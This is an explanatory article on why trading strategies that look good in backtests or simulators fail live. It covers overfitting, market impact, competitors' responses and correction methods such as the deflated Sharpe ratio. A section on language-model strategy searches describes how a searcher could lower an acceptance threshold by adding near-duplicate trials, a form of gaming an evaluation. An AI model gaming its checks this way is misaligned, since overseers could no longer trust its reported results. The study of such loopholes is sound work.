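# Market simulators, backtest overfitting and the Lucas critique: why strategies learned offline can fail in live use

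## What can go wrong between a successful test and live use?

A trading strategy is a rule for when to buy an asset, when to sell it and how much to trade. Because trying a new rule in the market is expensive, investors usually test it offline first, using records of past prices or a computer model of a market. Governments and central banks similarly test proposed tax or interest-rate rules in models of the economy. A rule that does well offline may still do badly in live use, for different kinds of reasons.

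A learned strategy is a rule fitted to data or trained in a simulator. The crudest way to get one is to try every setting and keep the best. Reinforcement learning is a more elaborate method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward (for a trading program, usually profit) and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds to increase that reward. The test is often a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past market data. The alternative is an agent-based model, a simulated market in which many actors each follow a rule, and prices result from their trading instead of being read from a file.

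### One rule, from data to orders

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) tested a simple rule that trades one stock once a month. Its four settings are the business day of the month on which to enter, the number of days to hold the position, the loss at which to exit early, and whether to bet on the price rising or falling. They ran 8,800 combinations over the same 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth. The best-performing combination was to buy on the eleventh business day of the month and hold for four days, selling sooner if the loss reached the stock's volatility, the usual size of its price swings.

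"Winning" here means having the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The annual figure is

SR = (μ / σ) × √q,

where μ is the average return above the risk-free rate in one period, σ is the standard deviation and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats a safe government security by 8 per cent a year on average, with yearly swings of about 8 per cent around that average, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. The mid-month rule scored 1.27. A standard test of this one rule, taken alone, put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at under 1 per cent.

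The four years of prices used to choose the rule are in-sample data, and prices that played no part in the choice are out-of-sample data. Suppose the trader is satisfied and goes live. On the next eleventh business day, the trader sends an order to an exchange, which handles it using the limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders arranged by price. The rule can then lose money because its good record was luck, because the trader's own orders move the price, or because other people learn of the rule and trade differently.

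### Luck

In the example, the good test result was luck. Bailey and colleagues had generated the prices as a random walk, in which past changes don't help predict the next one, so no day of the month was better than any other. But some of the 8,800 combinations were bound to buy just before a few chance rises, and the search picked the one that gained most from them. Choosing a strategy because it fits chance patterns in past data is called backtest overfitting, and it makes the strategy's measured performance overstate its real performance.

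Testing a tuned rule on a second series of prices can expose overfitting. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues tuned a monthly trading rule on one random price series, then ran the best version on another. In one run, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 on the first series to −0.18 on the second. Over 400 runs, it averaged about 0.9 in-sample and about zero out-of-sample, as expected of a rule with no merit.

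Real prices leave more room for argument, since they might contain a genuine calendar effect. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Dangers of Data-Driven Inference*, tried 9,452 calendar rules on a hundred years of the Dow Jones index. The best was to stay out of the market on Mondays. It returned 8.66 per cent a year, against 4.63 per cent for holding shares throughout. Judged alone, the Monday rule had a p-value below 0.002, meaning that a rule with no advantage would do this well by chance less than once in 500 times. Once they allowed for the whole search, the p-value rose to 0.24, too weak to support any conclusion. (The size of that correction depends on the statistics of selection, which the next section takes up.)

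The obvious safeguard is to hold back some data and test the best-performing strategy on it, but this works only once. A researcher who dislikes the out-of-sample result, adjusts the strategy and tests again is now using the held-back data to choose the strategy too. The textbook chapter *The Dangers of Backtesting* reports a conclusion from the literature that only live trading is truly out-of-sample.

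A calendar rule can fail because other traders discovered the effect and competed it away, or because the effect never existed, as in the random-walk example. The rule's owner may well give the first explanation, but can't tell from the losses alone which is correct.

### The trader's own orders

Even if the stock really does tend to rise in the four days after the eleventh business day, the trader still has to buy it from somebody.

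A simple backtest can understate what a large order would cost in live trading. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example order book in which the highest bid is $585.33 and the lowest offers are 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. An order to buy 900 shares at once uses up all four offers, at an average price of $586.30. The simplest kind of backtest would fill the order at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, about $585.64, and understate the total cost by roughly $600. The order also raises the lowest offer to $586.95, about a dollar higher than before. This change in price caused by a trader's own orders is called market impact.

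Large investors try to limit it by carrying out a large order as a series of small ones, which together make up a metaorder. Some impact remains, and on average it follows a fairly regular pattern, the square-root law:

I = c × σ × √(Q / V).

Here I is the price change as a percentage, σ the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the metaorder, V the stock's total daily trading volume and c a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, checked the pattern on every liquid stock on the Tokyo exchange over eight years, using records that let them follow individual trading desks. The exponent averaged 0.489, within statistical error of one half, and c averaged 0.842.

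These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what market impact costs the monthly rule. Take a stock with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. A trader who holds it for four days a month holds it for about 48 days a year, so the yearly standard deviation is at most about 2% × √48, or 14 per cent. A Sharpe ratio of 1.27 then means a profit of 17 or 18 per cent a year, about 1.5 per cent per trade. An order for a tenth of the day's volume pushes the price up by 0.842 × 2% × √0.1, or 0.53 per cent, by the time it is filled. If the price climbs along the same square-root curve while the order fills, the trader pays on average two thirds of that increase, or 0.36 per cent, above the starting price. Selling costs about the same, assuming that the first push has faded by then. Impact therefore takes about 0.7 of the 1.5 per cent. At 40 per cent of the day's volume, it takes 1.4, which is nearly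 all the profit.

The constant c is less certain than the square-root form. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that form in 178 days of trading in Apple shares, but estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from an anonymous record, which makes the estimates of c harder to trust. With c at 0.34, the costs above would fall by more than half.

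An analyst can subtract a formula's estimate of price impact from a backtest's results, but the simulated market still does not respond to the strategy's trades. A replay simulator plays back recorded orders as they arrived on the day, whatever the user does. When Balch and colleagues put large orders into a replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. They also built an interactive simulator with 100 simple artificial traders, in which later orders depend on what the user does, and there the price settled at a new level. A strategy trained by reinforcement learning in the replay might learn to profit from the drift back, which a real market may not offer. Balch and colleagues thought the lasting change was closer to existing models of impact, but they did not say which simulator was more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real trading day without the order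 in question.

### Other people's responses

Market impact happens even if nobody knows the rule exists, but a rule can also fail because competitors discover it. Heavy buying on every eleventh business day shows up in the trading volume, and a competitor who spots it can buy on the tenth and sell to the trader on the eleventh. The price rise then comes a day early, so the trader buys after it and, if enough competitors join in, buys at the peak. The backtest may have been accurate about the past, but its prices came from a market in which nobody was trading ahead of this rule.

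Something similar happened to commodity index funds. They hold futures, contracts for delivery at a later date, and have to replace each contract before it expires. Frenk and Turbeville, of the nonprofit organisation Better Markets, describe how funds that track the most popular index follow a public rule and make the switch between the fifth and ninth business days of each month. *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment* (2010) reports that strategies designed to exploit the switch had Sharpe ratios as high as 4.39 between 2000 and March 2010, while the switch's price impact cost index investors 3.6 per cent a year. The profits of those strategies grew with the money in index funds and shrank as more capital competed for the same trade.

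In *The order flow cost of index rolling in commodity futures markets*, Irwin, Sanders and Yan (2023) found that the switch between contracts affected prices from 1991 to 2011, but they found no effect from 2012 to 2019. They attribute the change to electronic trading, which brought in many more participants willing to take the other side. Other people's adjustments can apparently lower the cost of following a strategy as well as raise it.

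Many pension funds and other large investors hold shares and bonds in fixed proportions, so after shares have done well they must sell some, often at the end of the month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025) estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in this calendar-driven selling pressure lowers US share returns by 17 basis points (0.17 per cent) over the next day. The effect almost entirely reverses within two weeks. They roughly estimated the cost to investors at about $16 billion a year and found that random timing would remove most of it. Some of that cost arises because the investors' own trades move prices, and the estimate does not separate this from the harm that competitors do by trading first. Those competitors sometimes work inside the funds. In an account for the CFA Institute, Harvey recalls a chief investment officer confirming,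 when asked, that the fund was trading ahead of its own rebalancing and that of other pension funds.

### What more data can fix

A longer price history reduces the effect of luck on a backtest. The measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. That is 0.5 for four years and 0.2 for 25, so the luckiest of a given number of worthless rules looks less impressive as the record grows. But using a longer history assumes that the market stayed much the same throughout. When Sullivan and colleagues split ninety years of the Dow into seven shorter periods, the best calendar rule changed from each period to the next.

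More data helps less with estimating market impact. Price records alone add little. A record of who sent which orders, like the one from Tokyo, helps more, but it still gives only an average over orders that other people chose to send, and it includes no day when this trader's order was also in the book. An estimate of c may be good enough for a small order executed slowly but poor for one larger than nearly any in the record.

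More historical data may not help a trader predict how other people will respond to a trading rule. Nobody was responding to the rule before it came into use, so twenty years of prices from that period hold no more information about the response than five. The longer record may even do harm if it makes the trader more confident in a pattern that will last only until people trade on it. Similar cases from the past give some hints, but the size and duration of the effect would have been hard to predict in the case of the commodity funds. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument about economic policy in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique.

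A small live trial can provide some of the evidence that the records lack. A rule that tested well only by luck should show no edge at any trade size. If the problem is market impact, the rule will do well with ten shares and badly with ten thousand. If competitors respond to the rule, it will start well and then fade, perhaps only after the trader has committed a large sum.

### Why this matters in debates about AI risk

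In some accounts of AI risk, a system becomes vastly more capable in relative isolation inside a laboratory, before the outside world has had much chance to respond. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts that picture with one in which progress depends on feedback from real-world use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the second view, arguing that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design, and that deployment gives people many chances to intervene. On this view, an AI could not become skilled in markets and institutions by offline training. It would have to learn by acting in them, which would be slow because people take time to respond, and the people it was learning from could see what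 it was doing. Much then depends on how well training in games and simulated environments transfers to messier real-world tasks, a question the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

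## Why does the best of many backtests disappoint?

Sullivan, Timmermann and White found that the evidence for staying out of the market on Mondays was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for having tried 9,452 calendar rules. The size of the adjustment needed depends on how many strategies were tried, how similar they are and how many years of data the search used.

### The best of N worthless strategies

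Suppose a trader backtests N strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and keeps the one with the highest measured ratio. With y years of data, luck alone spreads the measured ratios around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√y. To work out how high the best one should be, Bailey and colleagues used a theorem about extremes. For large N, the largest of N independent draws from a bell curve follows a known distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and its average is easy to calculate. The expected best Sharpe ratio is

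E[best] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of two values, one that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N and a higher one that it exceeds with probability 1/(eN).

A trader who tries 45 unrelated, worthless strategies on five years of prices should expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. One standard normal draw in 45 exceeds 2.01, and one in 122 exceeds 2.40. Weighting these thresholds by 0.42 and 0.58 gives 2.24, the approximate expected maximum of 45 draws. Dividing that by √5, for the five years of data, gives the Sharpe ratio of 1.

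Solving for y instead gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years that keeps the expected best ratio down to a chosen target:

minimum length ≈ ([expression in square brackets] / target)² < 2 ln N / target².

The bound on the right is easy to remember but loose: for 45 trials and a target of 1 it gives 7.6 years instead of 5. The formula itself gives these values:

| Independent trials | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best ratio, 5 years | Years needed to keep it at 1 |
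|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

If someone tests 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio averages about 1 across searches, but it exceeds 1 in only about 44 per cent of them. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who goes beyond 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. They are right that even a simple search can mislead. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, enough for an expected best ratio of 2.6 on one year of data.

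The formula assumes independent trials, but the trials in a real search rarely are. For the 8,800 versions of the monthly rule in the previous section, it predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 over four years. The best version scored 1.27, which is about what the formula predicts for 100 independent rules. Many of the versions were nearly the same bet, since buying on the eleventh business day and holding for four days differs little from holding for five. One result isn't enough to determine the effective number of trials, but here it was probably far below 8,800. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating it with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of returns.

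An investor who sees only the best backtest can't adjust for how many were tried. Bailey and colleagues compare this to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 1,024 people, telling half of them that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager repeats this with only the people whose last forecast was correct. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people.

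### When overfitting leads to losses

If prices follow a random walk, an overfitted strategy should earn nothing on new data, before trading costs. Bailey and colleagues showed that it can lose money even before costs when returns have memory, meaning that past profits affect later ones.

One experiment generated random profit records of 1,000 steps, with each step independent of those before it, then cut each record in half and picked the one with the best first half. The records picked this way had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second. A second version shifted every record so that all had the same average over the full 1,000 steps. If that average is zero, a record that gained in the first half must lose exactly as much in the second, so picking the best first half means picking the worst second half. This reversal follows from the arithmetic of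 the shift and is little evidence about markets, where nothing forces a strategy's total profit to be zero.

Their other example is more realistic. A strategy's cumulative profit m is pulled back towards a long-run level μ:

m(t) = (1 − φ)μ + φ × m(t−1) + σε(t),

where ε(t) is a random shock, σ sets its size and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap from μ that remains after one step. With φ at 0.995, half the gap closes in about 138 steps. Over the next T steps the expected change in profit is (1 − φᵀ)(μ − m), which is negative whenever m is above μ. A search for the best past profit tends to pick a strategy that is far above its long-run level and so has a long way to fall.

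Crowded trades and bursting bubbles might produce this kind of memory. But Bailey and colleagues state their conclusion for memory in general, and it holds only where profits tend to reverse. If gains tended to follow gains, choosing the past winner would help. We therefore need evidence to tell whether overfitted strategies lose money or merely fail to make any. The next section reports what happened to strategies in live trading.

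### Using held-out data more than once

A hold-out test has its stated error rate only if it is used on a single strategy. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a headache pill. If a useless pill has a 5 per cent chance of passing a trial, a company that tests it in twenty colours should expect one colour to pass.

The expected-maximum formula also applies to held-out data. A trader who tests ten worthless strategies on one held-out year and keeps the best should expect it to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 for that year. Revising the strategy after each test can be worse, because the trader adapts each new version to chance patterns in that year's data.

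Even a strategy's first test on held-out data may be biased. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that researchers already know roughly how markets behaved in that period and may design for it without meaning to. Holding data back also leaves less for designing the strategy. They cite advice against the method for samples of fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. And if the trader holds back the latest years, they design the strategy without the data most likely to resemble the future.

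The cleanest remedy is to wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues mention that Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) describes two methods from machine learning that make it safer to reuse a test set by limiting how much the searcher learns from each look. The "reusable holdout" keeps the test set valid when each question depends on earlier answers, and the "Ladder" reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

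### Repeating the search on reshuffled history

A researcher who has kept the returns of every strategy can allow for the search without counting independent trials. The econometrician Halbert White published this method in 2000 as the "reality check", and Sullivan and colleagues had used it on the calendar rules.

The researcher first calculates each rule's average gain over a benchmark, such as holding the index. A computer then builds an artificial history by drawing stretches of days at random from the real one, using the same days for every rule. It subtracts each rule's actual average gain from that rule's average gain in the artificial history, so that no rule has a true advantage, and records the best result. The computer repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best rule did at least as well as the real winner.

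All the rules share the same reshuffled days, so near-copies still produce similar results, and the method automatically gives them less weight than independent attempts. Pav (2026) notes in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* that Hansen later improved on White's test. White's test is less likely to detect a good rule if the search also included many hopeless ones, and Hansen's version reduces their influence.

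### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different check is to see whether the selection process picks strategies that also do well on other data. The procedure of Bailey and colleagues has five steps:

1. Put the daily profits and losses of all N strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, for example 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks as in-sample data and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
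4. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median strategy out of sample. If in-sample rank does not predict out-of-sample rank, this should happen about half the time. For the monthly rule fitted to a random walk, it happened in 55 per cent of splits. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much above the 1.27 found on the random walk, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 per cent.

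The method has more trouble detecting modest skill. With one strategy at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 99 at zero, over 1,000 days, the estimated probability of overfitting was 70 to 80 per cent, because some worthless strategy usually beat the good one on half the data. With 2,000 days of data, it fell to between 40 and 50 per cent.

All this assumes that the blocks represent the future and that the table is complete. Leaving out failed trials distorts the ranks, and adding hopeless strategies makes a mediocre winner rank well. The measure also only compares strategies with each other, so a strategy can outrank the others and still lose money. A group of equally good strategies gets a high probability of overfitting because the choice among them is arbitrary.

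### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that compares the winner with a bar that rises as the search goes on. The bar is an estimate of the best result that luck alone would produce:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

The expression in square brackets is the same as before, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

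DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1)/4) × SR²) ),

where SR is the winner's ratio per period and T is the number of returns. Φ turns the result into a probability, and a common pass mark is 0.95. The denominator allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. "Skew" measures how lopsided they are and "kurt" how often extreme values occur, so a strategy with many small gains and a few huge losses finds it harder to pass.

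With a single trial, the threshold a result must beat is zero, so someone who writes down one hypothesis in advance and tests it once needs much weaker evidence than someone who reports the best of a thousand attempts.

The test assumes that the trials are comparable draws and that N and V are accurate. When trials are correlated, counting near-copies as separate attempts makes N too large and the bar too high, but their similar scores also reduce V, which lowers the bar.

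A pass or fail doesn't measure how good the winner is. In Pav's simulations, an older method called James–Stein shrinkage often estimated the winner's true ratio better than the obvious method, which takes the measured ratio and subtracts the maximum expected from luck. Shrinkage moves the winner's measured ratio towards the average of all the strategies, nearly all the way if luck alone could explain the spread of the ratios, and only a little if the spread is much wider than that. In tests with 10 to 1,000 strategies, shrinkage was clearly best when the true ratios followed a bell curve, and did less well when the strategies fell into two sharply separate groups, one good and one bad.

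### Letting a language model search

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied these corrections to strategies proposed by language models. The first search used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and daily data on 453 large US companies. The model assembled strategies from a fixed menu of signals and rules, and the system tested each one on prices from 2017 to 2021. The system recorded every test, so N was a count, not an estimate. The search used no data from 2022 to 2025. The backtests included the costs of commissions, spreads, borrowing and market impact.

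The model proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid, and the record contained 102 trials, including the starting entries. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using a momentum indicator and trading volume. Its in-sample Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares. If it had been the only strategy tried, five years of data would have put its ratio 3.8 standard errors above zero. But with 102 trials, the ratio had to be compared with 1.21 instead of zero. The difference of 0.48, multiplied by √5, is about 1.07 standard errors. This corresponds to a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 needed to pass.

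On the later data, the winning strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18. It gained 4.7 per cent over four years, while holding the shares returned 40.8 per cent. The probability of backtest overfitting had been only 0.01, so anyone relying on that measure alone would have accepted the strategy. Most of the other candidates lost money, and the winner still ranked above them.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, as the Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 in-sample to −0.33 out-of-sample. Gençay also ran five shorter GPT-4.1 searches of 18 trials each. Their winners made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated test. Holding the shares over the same years had a ratio of 0.60, so there is little evidence that the searches helped.

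Some of these strategies may still have had a real advantage. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to stand two standard errors above zero, and Gençay's test period for US shares lasted four years. In a separate experiment with 39 exchange-traded funds and a nine-year test period, holding an S&P 500 fund passed, as did holding all 39 funds. Trend-following did not pass, although it returned 55 per cent over the nine years.

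Correcting for the number of trials does not remove look-ahead bias, the use in a backtest of information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. Gençay showed this by planting a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 out-of-sample, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, a perfect score. Testing on new data doesn't reveal the bias if that data has the same leak. The language models could not build such a strategy because none of the signals on their menu contained future prices. They may still have learned about the period in training, a problem covered in a later section.

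### Searching against the correction

In those experiments the correction came after the search. In the follow-up study, Gençay built it into the search, so the system accepted a strategy only if it met the current threshold. A searcher can then also succeed by lowering the threshold.

A searcher with a promising strategy can help it pass by testing many mediocre variations, because these reduce V. Suppose a search has run N trials and adds one whose score equals the average so far. The extra trial raises the luck factor in square brackets by a fraction of roughly 1/(2N ln N), but it reduces the measured spread, √V, by a larger fraction, about 1/(2N). At 100 trials, the first effect raises the bar by 0.11 per cent and the second lowers it by 0.5 per cent.

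Gençay checked this by adding 30 near-average duplicates to the records of 12 real searches, which lowered the bar by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum value for V in advance reduced the drop to 0.05, and a rule that the bar may never go down eliminated it.

A script produced those duplicates, so the experiment shows that the loophole exists but not that a language model would find it. The evidence that one would is thin. When GPT-4.1 could see the bar, 69 per cent of its proposals were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 per cent when it saw only raw results and 64 per cent with a bar that could not fall. Each figure is the median of three runs. Bailey and colleagues had already warned against using the probability of backtest overfitting to guide a search, because a search that optimises any measure of overfitting will overfit that measure too.

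The study covered 53 searches of up to 100 candidate strategies each. In 37 of them, a strategy had to pass a threshold to be certified, and 36 of those searches produced no certified strategy. The other 16 searches had no threshold, and each reported a strategy. None of the selected strategies, with or without a threshold, had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio statistically distinguishable from zero. The one strategy that passed the threshold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

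Using one measure of correlation, Gençay also estimated that about 100 trials contained only six to eight independent streams of returns. Counting every trial therefore set the bar higher than necessary, by 0.19 to 0.36 in annual Sharpe ratio. Gençay kept the full count because using the effective number would have opened another loophole. Adding many near-identical trials would reduce the effective number as well as V.

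### What strictness costs

Gençay included no genuinely good strategy, so these results can't show how often the threshold rejects one. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, tested this by giving some candidates in simulated searches a known advantage. One set of simulations used market movements from 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds. When the advantage was weak, about 1.5 standard errors in the training data, always choosing the highest Sharpe ratio picked a worthless strategy in 19 per cent of runs. With a combination of four tests, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, only 3 per cent of accepted strategies were worthless, but the tests accepted a strategy in only 7 per cent of runs. When the advantage was four standard errors, they accepted one in 98 per cent of runs, but always choosing the highest Sharpe ratio was then almost never wrong.

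The test results depend heavily on how returns are measured. When Zheng first ran the tests on total returns, ordinary market swings hid each strategy's own contribution, and the tests rejected every strategy, including those planted with a real advantage of four standard errors. Subtracting the market return fixed the problem. Without planted advantages to check against, a user would probably have concluded that the candidates were bad.

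### Counting trials when trials are cheap

A search of 100 candidates with GPT-4.1 cost Gençay about $1.80. At that price, 10,000 trials would cost $180, and if they were independent and worthless, the best should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 on five years of data. An investor who knows about all 10,000 can require a higher Sharpe ratio to account for them, and the threshold only has to be about 1.5 times as high as for 100. But if the investor believes that the strategy was the first idea tried, the result appears to be nearly four standard errors above zero.

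Automation makes that mistake easier, because a program can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any result. A stronger model than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, may propose better strategies, but each one it discards still counts as a trial. Recording trials can also save money. In three of Gençay's searches, the system stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials, cost about ten cents each, and certified nothing. All but one of the full-length searches with a bar also certified nothing.

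Even a complete record of one search omits the trials that other people ran before it. Language models suggest momentum and reversal strategies because their training text describes them, and some of those strategies became well known because they did well in old price data. Testing them again on the same data repeats part of the original selection, but the system records it as a fresh trial. Testing an idea only on prices from after its publication avoids most of this problem but leaves fewer years of data.

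## How much do strategies lose once they are traded?

Gençay's best strategy lost most of its Sharpe ratio on later data, but that result came from a single search. Larger comparisons cover hundreds of strategies from investment banks and academic journals. In most of these comparisons, the typical strategy lost between two fifths and three quarters of its measured performance but still made a small profit before trading costs. So overfitted strategies seem to end up with smaller profits more often than steady losses.

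### Commercial strategies before and after launch

Banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other large investors, usually on the strength of a backtest. In 2017 Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez published a comparison of 215 such products before and after launch. The products averaged 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 products did as well live as in the backtest, and 65 (30 per cent) had a negative live ratio. Some of those 65 were probably just unlucky, since a strategy with a true ratio of 0.31 has about a one-in-four chance of a negative result over 4.6 years.

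A summary of the same paper, Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), reports that the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because strategies with more settings have more versions to try. But the comparison can't rule out that markets also adapted to the strategies. The sample was also selected. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the 215 strategies came from a database of about 3,000, and nobody outside the banks knows how many others the banks tested and never launched.

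Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, repeated the exercise with 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, launched between 2009 and 2025. Liu rescaled every strategy to a volatility of 10 per cent and compared the year before launch with the year after. The average return fell from 4.1 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and the corresponding Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. These figures exclude transaction costs, so investors will have done worse.

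Liu also compared each strategy with others of its type, such as momentum strategies, which buy whatever has recently risen. Much of the fall was common to the whole type. Strategies launched when their type had just had an unusually bad year improved afterwards by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the best years lost about 3.5 to 4.5 points. A bank that launches whichever type has just done well would therefore disappoint its clients even if it never overfitted a rule. These figures are simple group averages, however. The effect was no longer significant when Liu compared only strategies of the same type launched in the same year, although that comparison removes most of the differences in market conditions.

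### Does a better backtest predict better results?

A backtest could still help in choosing between strategies that lost three quarters of their performance, if the best ones in the backtest remained the best in practice. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, tested this on 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for designing and backtesting trading strategies. They ran each algorithm on at least six months of later prices that its author could not have seen. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for users who had run more backtests, as the theory of selection predicts.

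That relationship is weak partly because the later results are noisy. Over six months, a measured Sharpe ratio varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true ratios differed between algorithms with a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing all of them would have explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in the measured ratios. The backtests explained much less.

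In Liu's data, an extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with an extra 0.14 points in the year after. This fell to 0.03 when Liu measured live returns relative to strategies of the same type, so most of the backtest's predictive power was for how the type as a whole would perform.

In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) combined several statistical corrections for overfitting, including the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting, into a single score that their company uses in its product. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above a worthless one 99 per cent of the time. On real prices they had set aside, its rank correlation with later results was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. They think few of the real strategies had any advantage left to find. If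 so, a score that rejected nearly all of them would have been right, even though it could not rank them.

The backtest result also depends on the software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) compared five backtesting programs by running 15 strategies through each, using the same data and trading costs. With costs set to zero, all five programs gave identical results. With costs, total returns differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 strategies, but by up to 3.71 points for those that traded most. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another. Yin and colleagues found bugs and confusing defaults, including a setting in the Backtrader library that divides the user's commission rate by 100. An error like that makes a strategy that trades often look much better than it is, and a test on new data with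 the same program would not reveal it.

### What happens after publication

Academic predictors of stock returns, such as a company's recent growth or past share price, offer a way to separate luck from the response of other traders, because the data in the original study end before the study appears in a journal. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies across both dates. For each predictor, they formed a long-short portfolio, which buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

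The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month in the original sample, which typically covered 27 years. It earned 0.402 per cent a month in the nearly five years between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.264 per cent after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, the declines from the original sample were 26 per cent and 58 per cent respectively.

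McLean and Pontiff argue that a fall in a predictor's returns before publication should mainly reflect luck in the original sample, because few investors know about the predictor yet. Some may have learned of it early, from a draft or their own research, and their trading would add to the fall, so luck lowers returns by at most 26 per cent. Luck can't explain the additional fall after publication, since its effect should already have disappeared from the earlier results, so trading by investors who read the research lowers returns by at least 32 per cent.

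This inference needs several assumptions:

- The 26 per cent is accurate. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 46 per cent.
- Nothing else reduced returns at the same time. Trading became much cheaper over these decades, which would have weakened many predictors whether or not anyone published them. McLean and Pontiff controlled for general trends over time and the result held.
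- Journals did not select on the later returns. If a predictor stopped working while the paper was under review, the authors might have found it harder to publish. The surviving predictors would then look better than they should in the years before publication, and some of the effect of luck would show up only afterwards.

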